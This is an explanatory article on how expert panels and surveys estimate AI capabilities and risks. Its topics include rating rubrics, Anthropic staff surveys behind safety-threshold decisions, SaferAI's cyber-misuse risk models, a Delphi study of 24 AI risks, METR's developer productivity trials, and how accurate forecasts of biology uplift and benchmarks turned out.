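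*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) presents ADeLe, a method for rating both test questions and AI models on 18 scales. Researchers wrote a rubric for each scale that describes how much of an ability or kind of knowledge a question demands, from level 0 to level 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation resembles METR's time horizon, but uses a rated level instead of the time a human takes.

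The judgement in ADeLe is therefore mostly in the rubrics. Once the researchers have written them, anyone can apply them in the same way and check the ratings against those of other raters. But consistent ratings can be wrong if a rubric describes the wrong thing. The best evidence for a rubric is that its ratings predict which new questions a model will get right, and Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe in this way.

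In a three-round Delphi study in 2026, senior engineers ranked pieces of code by how easy they were to understand. The procedure was more structured than the one METR used to estimate task length, but a ranking is less useful to an evaluator who needs to know how long a task takes. If engineers rank program A as clearer than program B, a change to B might take 10% longer than a change to A, or ten times as long. The same engineers could instead estimate how many hours a newcomer would need to fix a fault in each program, and an experiment could check those estimates.

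### Weights in a definition of AGI

A capability score that combines several abilities can also depend on judgement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored 57%, including 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information.

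No panel estimated these weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and the choice has a large effect on the total. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available for the other nine abilities. If memory storage had weight w and the others shared the rest equally, its score would be

(1 − w) × 57/90.

That gives 57% when w is 10%, 44% when w is 30%, and 32% when w is 50%.

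An expert panel could not say which of these weights is correct without knowing what the total is supposed to predict. A weight is a rate of exchange between abilities, so it needs an outcome in which to measure the exchange. The organisers could choose month-long software projects and ask:

"Suppose an AI system matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities and attempts 100 such projects. How many will it complete to the client's satisfaction? How many will it complete if it has no long-term memory storage? How many will it complete if it cannot process sound?"

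Suppose an expert answers 80, 20 and 75. Losing memory storage means 60 fewer projects and losing hearing means 5 fewer, so memory storage should count 12 times as much as hearing for this kind of work. The same expert might rank hearing above memory storage for answering short telephone calls.

Even then, one weight per ability may not be enough. Adding up points assumes that an ability contributes the same amount whatever else the system can do, but in the PMCoder experiment memory helped much more when the agent also had a planner. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory. A panel could estimate outcomes for combinations of abilities instead, but ten abilities that are each present or absent make 1,024 combinations, so the organisers would have to choose a few that matter.

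### Staff judgements in safety decisions

Anthropic has used the opinions of its own staff to help decide whether a model is capable enough to require stronger safeguards. One threshold in its safety policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff who used the model heavily for coding. None thought it met the threshold. They estimated that it raised their productivity by a median of 100% and a mean of 220%, so a few very high answers raised the mean a lot.

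The survey became more important with the next model. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic's system card says the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. None of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

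Sixteen is a normal size for an expert panel, and these respondents knew the model and the job well. But the survey lacked several features of a structured elicitation. The respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close to the threshold each of them thought the model was. All sixteen could answer no even if each saw a 40% chance that the model qualified.

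The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and that four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Discussion can remove misunderstandings, as it did in the reef study. However, if organisers question only the people who say that a model has crossed a threshold, the number who say so can only fall. Organisers should also question the people who say no, and then let everyone answer again in private.

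The organisers could also use the four-step format to ask a more precise question: of 100 recent tasks by new researchers, how many would the model have completed acceptably without help? Anthropic could then have the model try some of those tasks and compare the results with the answers. Self-reported productivity is harder to check and can be badly wrong.

OpenAI has asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers have clear units, but they measure how much people value the agents, and a researcher might value a tool mainly because it makes the work more pleasant.

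Later assessments rely more on evidence from outside the staff. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic and whether the new model would do so. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It wrote the first draft of the summary in the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

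In November, METR published a longer investigation of Anthropic, with some of the evidence redacted. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR inferred this from a capability index rather than from how productive staff felt. METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but that required judgement because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

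Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses the company's own models as raters instead of people. It estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. A model can rate far more work than a staff panel and apply the same written definition every time, but if it consistently applies that definition too generously, a larger sample would not reveal the error. Anthropic could test for this by asking researchers outside the company to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. It would also need to have one fixed model rate both the February and the August work, because otherwise some of the increase could come from a change of rater.

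## How have panels turned benchmark scores into estimates of real-world risk?

No formula converts a benchmark score into the probability of a real attack, so researchers have asked experts to estimate how the two are related, as in the malware example.

The panel estimates a probability for each of several tasks of increasing difficulty, and the estimates form a curve. Evaluators can then find the hardest task a new model can solve and read the corresponding probability off the curve without reconvening the experts. This works only if the hardest task a model can solve is a good indicator of how useful the model would be to an attacker.

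### A pilot with five hacking exercises

Murray and colleagues tried this in March 2025 on that single step of an attack. They invited 20 people who knew about both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, nine attended, and two left after the first hour. The participants came from the British and American governments, the technology company Cisco, the French research institute Inria, a think tank and a security company. One participant, Pierre-François Gimenez, also co-wrote the paper.

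The organisers split the participants into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Both groups went through the five Cybench exercises from easiest to hardest in an online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. Each estimate was a single probability without bounds, so the results show how far the experts disagreed but not how unsure each one was.

The averages below come from the individual second-round answers that Murray and colleagues published. The starting point was a 25% chance that a gang without an AI model would succeed.

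| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

There are seven experts behind the first two rows and only five behind the other three, two of them in group B.

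The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve exercises that had taken the fastest team up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models raised the gang's chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

The five experts' estimates for the hardest exercise average 58%, but none of them was close to that. Two said 38%, two said 70% and one said 75%. Group A argued that a model this capable would help many gangs a great deal because their technical skills are limited. Group B argued that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while a real attack involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

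Both groups accepted that the model could solve the exercise but disagreed about what this implied. Murray and colleagues note that testing the model on more exercises of the same kind would therefore not settle the disagreement. They recommend research on whether such exercises predict success in real attacks, and tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

Discussion may have contributed to the split. On the fourth exercise, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after hearing two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. The range within group A shrank from 20 points to 5, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. A member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on an exercise's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. The five final answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than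 to five. However, the groups were so small that they could also have differed from the start. More groups with randomly assigned members, as in the reef study, would help separate the two explanations.

Some participants felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time. But among the five experts who answered every question, the average estimate was almost the same for the third exercise as for the second, although the fastest human team had taken about three times as long to solve the third. One of the five considered it tedious rather than difficult. Ranking exercises by solving time is a weakness here, because a tedious task may be easy for a model.

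Besides the missing time limit, participants asked about the company's defences and the gang's skill at using language models, which the question didn't specify. It also didn't specify whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once in several attempts. For future studies, Murray and colleagues suggest defining the scenario in more detail, recruiting more people and allowing more time for discussion.

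### From one probability to a year's damage

The pilot covered one step, but a regulator deciding whether a risk is acceptable needs to know the total harm. Aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In December 2025, SaferAI, the organisation that had led the pilot, published a method for producing comparable figures for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general approach, which splits a scenario into factors and multiplies them:

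expected damage per year = number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and all of them have to succeed. If sᵢ means that step i succeeds, then

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where each term is the probability of a step given that the attacker has completed the one before. Modest help at every step can therefore make a large difference. If an attack has six steps that each succeed 80% of the time, 26% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each step to 90%, the figure doubles to 53%.

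*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur fraud to state espionage. The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from incident data and reports by security companies and government agencies. They also had an expert review each scenario. Their sources often gave very different values for the same statistic, partly because criminals and victims publish little about failed attacks.

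Next, they assigned each factor an indicator, meaning a benchmark whose results would inform the estimate. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people, so the experts had to judge that ability from technical exercises.

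BountyBench also has no reliable measure of difficulty. The researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. The ranking matters because experts assume that a model able to solve one task can also solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true of real models.

#### The work required of each expert

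Only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, had a human panel. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each of the scenario's ten factors, each expert had to make an estimate for five tasks of increasing difficulty on that factor's benchmark, or 50 estimates in all. The four-step format requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in each round, plus the reasons for them. Experienced forecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

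The researchers took several shortcuts to keep this manageable. One was to skip questions about any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Skipping one such step makes little difference, because AI can raise 85% to at most 100%, a relative increase of 18%. But the omissions compound, and if they skipped three such steps, their estimate could miss an increase of up to 63% in the chance that all three succeed.

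The researchers also tied each factor to only one benchmark. If a factor depended on both benchmarks, the experts would have to consider 25 combinations of results instead of five levels, and ten factors would need 250 estimates. When an attacker has to repeat a step, the experts gave one probability for all the repetitions, which is hard to work out in one's head. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of the panel.

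#### Simulating the total

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor. They then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of the total damage. This method is equivalent to averaging the experts' individual distributions of total damage with equal weights, which is called an equal-weight linear pool.

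Averaging the experts' answers for each factor before multiplying would give a different result. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes nothing. The first expert's answers imply 16 times the original damage and the second's imply no change, for an average of 8.5 times. Averaging each factor first would give 1.5⁴, or about 5 times. Experts who expect AI to help with one step often expect it to help with others, and drawing every factor from the same expert preserves that correlation.

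In the ransomware scenario, the panel's estimates implied more damage at each higher level of AI ability, and the uncertainty grew as well. The distribution of total damage was so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulations gave less than the mean, or "expected", damage, because a few very high values pulled the mean up. The researchers acknowledge that a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount.

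The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attacks has no upper limit. These disagreements still matter because the formula multiplies the quantities into the total.

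Some answers suggest that 50 estimates were too many to check carefully. One expert gave a value about a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of ability.

The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider intervals when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. They consider a high correlation rational for people who have the same information as their colleagues. But an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be confident and far from the average, so a low correlation isn't necessarily a fault.

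The panel's estimates rose more steeply with results on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench's real software flaws may be better evidence about real attacks, or the five tasks chosen from it may have covered a wider range of difficulty. If the first explanation is right, elicitation can help evaluators identify which benchmarks experts consider informative.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the simulations gave higher expected damage than the baseline when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. Expected damage was higher still when attackers had a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Because people supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, these results are much weaker evidence than the panel's own. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and had not yet compared them with records of real incidents.

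Experts don't have to estimate probabilities at every step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who chose typical attacks using records of more than 12,000 incidents. They asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This method relies less on judgement because researchers can measure some of those resources directly, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed.

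### Many small questions or one large one?

SaferAI's method assumes that experts estimate damage better by answering many narrow questions than by answering one broad one. In a later online discussion, a critic suggested instead giving cybersecurity experts a detailed description of what a new model can do and asking them for the median annual damage. The critic expected this to be more accurate, partly because two benchmark scores leave out most of what people know about a model.

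Jakub Kryś, one of the researchers behind the cyber scenarios, replied that panellists had said narrow questions were easier to reason about. Experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, and he feared that if asked about total damage, each of them would imagine a different scenario. Splitting the total also shows where the damage comes from, which can help companies decide which defences to strengthen.

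The critic's main objection was that multiplying factors leaves out how attackers and defenders adapt. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more gangs will attempt it. As losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the gangs will run out of easy targets. If AI doubles the chance of success and the higher profits double the number of attempts, the damage quadruples, but a panel that considers each factor separately may expect it only to double.

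An expert estimating the number of attempts can allow for some of this, because the question specifies what the model can do. But SaferAI's scenarios assume defences stay the same, which rules out one of the most important responses. Kryś agreed that this was probably the method's biggest drawback, although he doubted experts would account for it any better if asked directly about the total.

The critic also thought that agreement on narrow questions could be misleading. If experts agree on every factor but would give very different totals, they must disagree about how the factors combine. Because the simulation uses the organisers' formula, it would show a narrow range and hide this disagreement. This seems right, and organisers could guard against it by also asking each expert to estimate the total directly. If an expert's direct estimate differs by a factor of ten from the total calculated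 from their factors, the expert has either made a mistake or thinks the formula leaves out something important.

Whether splitting an estimate into factors improves accuracy depends on how an expert's errors on those factors are related. Suppose her direct estimate of the total is typically wrong by a factor of 5. If she estimates ten factors instead and her errors are independent, some will cancel out, and splitting does better as long as each answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 1.7. If her errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because she overrates AI in general, none cancel out, and that limit falls to about 1.2. Errors in the same direction are likely here because the same few benchmark tasks inform every estimate.

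There is little direct evidence on whether split or direct estimates work better for AI risks. Kryś pointed to *Uncertain Judgements*, a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting. He added that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of scenario. SaferAI wanted to check the split estimates against direct ones but had lacked the time and money.

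The pilot suggests that asking a narrow question isn't enough to give experts a shared understanding of it. The experts considered only one step of one attack, and their answers for the hardest exercise still ranged from 38% to 75%. To test whether splitting an estimate into factors makes it more accurate, organisers could choose a type of crime with good records, such as payment card fraud, and randomly assign experts to estimate last year's losses either directly or factor by factor.

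### A broad panel on 24 risks

In the much broader Delphi study, 272 experts answered direct questions about the final harm. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study in three rounds in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, according to a press release distributed by GlobeNewswire (2026).

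Each expert considered only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The experts answered once assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

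*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives these average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
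| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

With no new measures, the experts' average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it was at least 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The organisers kept the description of these measures short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor the answers. The experts may therefore have had very different measures in mind, so the gap between the two sets of estimates does not show what any particular policy would achieve.

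A more serious difficulty is that experts may interpret "catastrophe" differently. Estimates already put the economic damage from cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars, so AI might pass the $100 billion threshold by making existing crime somewhat worse. Killing a million people would require something far more extreme. An expert thinking of money and an expert thinking of deaths could give very different probabilities without disagreeing about the future. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

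The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average. It doesn't mean that nearly all the experts gave answers in this range, or that the true probability is 95% likely to lie within it. A larger panel would narrow the interval even if all its members made the same mistake.

Unlike SaferAI's panels, this one did not connect its estimates to any test result, so the study gives no rule for updating the 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks if a new model solves far more benchmark tasks than earlier ones. The study is more useful for comparing risks, because the experts used the same scale for every risk, although different experts rated different risks.

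Adding the probabilities would not give a meaningful overall chance of a catastrophe, because eighteen risks of at least 10% each add up to at least 180%. The categories also overlap. If criminals used AI to build a weapon that killed a million people, it could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Even separate catastrophes may have common causes, such as a race between developers that leads several of them to neglect safety.

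The table's figures for no new measures show how much the answer depends on these connections. If the five risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) ≈ 63%.

The chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 could be anywhere from 21.5%, if every catastrophe in the other four categories also counted as one under dangerous capabilities, to 89.9%, if no two could happen together. The individual answers can't narrow this range because the organisers never asked how likely the catastrophes were to occur together. They would have needed a separate question about the chance of at least one.

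## How accurate are expert estimates about AI when they can be checked?

Direct checks of expert estimates about AI are rare, but in 2025 METR measured how AI tools changed the time experienced programmers took to complete tasks, and asked the programmers and outside experts to predict the result. This is probably the closest test so far of the kind of judgement a memory panel would have to make.

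### Programmers' estimates of the effect of AI

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work the project needed, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without, averaging two hours per task.

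The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. Everyone expected AI to save time, and everyone was wrong:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time with AI for a task that takes 60 min without it |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less | 37 min |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 min |
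| Developers, before the work | 24% less | 46 min |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 48 min |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 min |

Chance could explain only part of the gap between the forecasts and the measured effect. The confidence interval for that effect runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in task time. Even if the true increase were 2%, tasks would have taken a third longer than the developers forecast and two thirds longer than the economists forecast.

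The developers were much better at judging which tasks would take long than at judging the effect of AI. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They had probably learned this from years of seeing how long their work took. They had no such feedback on the effect of AI, because nobody does the same task both with and without it. That may be why their estimate hardly changed after the study. Some developers also said that AI made the work less effortful, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said the study does not fully explain the gap.

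The developers estimated hours for each task under both conditions and still got the direction of the effect wrong. That is also the best format for the memory question, so a memory panel could make the same mistake. Estimates in hours are easy to check but not necessarily accurate.

The trial shows that averaging many opinions may not help. The economists' and machine-learning experts' average predictions were only one percentage point apart, and both were too low by a factor of almost 2. The trial does not test structured elicitation, because people gave single numbers without bounds and did not discuss or revise them. Discussion would have helped only if somebody on the panel had seen a reason to expect a slowdown.

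Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their code and the size and age of the projects contributed to the slowdown. Developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, and said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The result therefore applies to experts working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, and the researchers warn against assuming it holds for unfamiliar code or later models.

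### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks but considered the results unreliable (METR, 2026). The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

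The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

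METR thinks the missing tasks were those on which AI helps most, so the true saving is probably larger than the estimates. This inference depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. Developers overestimated the average effect in the first trial, but they may still know which tasks benefit more than others. If so, the 24% saving they forecast in early 2025 may have been premature.

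METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April, and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. The two can differ, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand, but the chart may be worth little if she would never have built it otherwise. The workers reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Nobody has compared these answers with a measurement, so they don't show whether people have become better at judging AI's effect on their work.

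Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports other self-reports, from informal polls in October 2026, in which some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That is far above the twofold acceleration that METR found at the company, but faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the company, underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

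### The record of software effort estimates

For decades, programmers have estimated how long software projects will take. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen (2003), found that 60% to 80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and the average overrun was 30% to 40%. Poor judgement is only one cause. Customers also add requirements during a project, and a customer who chooses the lowest of several bids will often choose one that is too low, even if the bids are right on average. An expert panel that isn't bidding for a contract at least avoids the bidding problem.

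Like the participants in the reef study, programmers tend to be overconfident. Jørgensen reported in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) that when professionals are 90% sure the effort a project takes will fall between a minimum and a maximum, it does so only 60% to 70% of the time.

Feedback doesn't always improve experts' estimates. In 2009, Jørgensen and Tanja Gruschke published an experiment in which 20 software professionals estimated and then completed the same five tasks. After each task, half of them spent at least 30 minutes analysing their estimates. Their estimates and judgements of uncertainty were no better than the other half's. In a follow-up with 83 professionals, people judged uncertainty more realistically after seeing how inaccurate other people's estimates had been than after seeing how inaccurate their own had been. They may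 have found it easier to explain away their own mistakes. Before asking panellists for intervals, organisers could therefore show them how earlier panels performed on similar questions.

Group discussion has shown some promise. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen asked 20 professionals to estimate the effort for one project separately, then put them into five groups of four to agree on an estimate. The groups' estimates were less optimistic and closer to the actual effort than the average of the individual estimates, possibly because the members together thought of more of the work involved. The study covered only one project, which most people had underestimated, so any change that raised the estimates would have looked like an improvement. But it suggests how discussion could correct an error that averaging leaves in place, by letting one person point out a task that the others have forgotten.

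### Biology tests and laboratory work

In another set of studies, AI passed a test sooner than experts had predicted but helped people in practice less than they had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about the risk of language models contributing to an epidemic.

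In one survey question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Most participants expected AI to match the best team after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, also helped to make this comparison.

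The date matters because the experts had linked it to a risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After seeing o3's result, an expert could reasonably move to 1.5%, or could reasonably conclude that the test was easier for AI than she had thought and so a weaker sign of danger. Events will hardly help to decide between the two figures, because a year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the first and 98.5% under the second.

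A laboratory trial tested a more immediate link, between access to AI and success at practical work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some of them without their usual biological safeguards. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

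| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against most of the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among about 77 people would have been about 0.4%.

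Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest off, perhaps because the virologists had forgotten how difficult the work is for a beginner. But the two groups gave similar estimates of the effect of AI. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI differed by 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 8, while the measured difference was slightly below zero. An organisation that needed an estimate of uplift would therefore have gained little by choosing one group over the other.

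The result only slightly changed forecasters' opinions about the wider risk. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together after the forecasters saw the result and each other's predictions. The small change may be reasonable, because the trial involved novices and mid-2025 models, while the forecast also covered skilled people, later models and accidents.

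The first biology result concerns predictions of when AI will reach a certain level, and the second concerns estimates of what a person can do with AI at that level. Murray and colleagues' malware panel had to make only the second kind of judgement, so a mistake about timing would not affect its estimates. However, people overestimated the practical help from AI in both the laboratory trial and METR's first programming trial, which is a reason to be careful with the panel's figures. Two trials with tools from the first half of 2025 are too few to justify lowering such estimates by a fixed amount.

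### Benchmarks and time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Several of the panel's short-term forecasts have been too low.

In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but the difference between 14% and 33% is only about three problems.

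In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase from 1.5 hours was more than four fifths of what the median expert had expected by December. Anthropic had published a system card for the model in April, so part of the surprise came from a delay in measuring a model that people already knew about.

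Early results like these can exaggerate how often experts underestimate the speed of AI progress. If an expert predicts that something will happen in 2030 and it happens in 2026, her error is clear right away, but if it is going to happen later than she predicted, nobody can confirm that until 2030 has passed. A fairer test uses questions that all close on the same date.

One such test is a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

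| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, which Murray and colleagues also used, some participants assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Those participants were partly predicting what companies would publish, not only what models could do.

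Participants also made both underestimates and overestimates on questions outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Forecasters in an older tournament more clearly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by 2025. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, domain experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The largest surprise was the olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that result a probability of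 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

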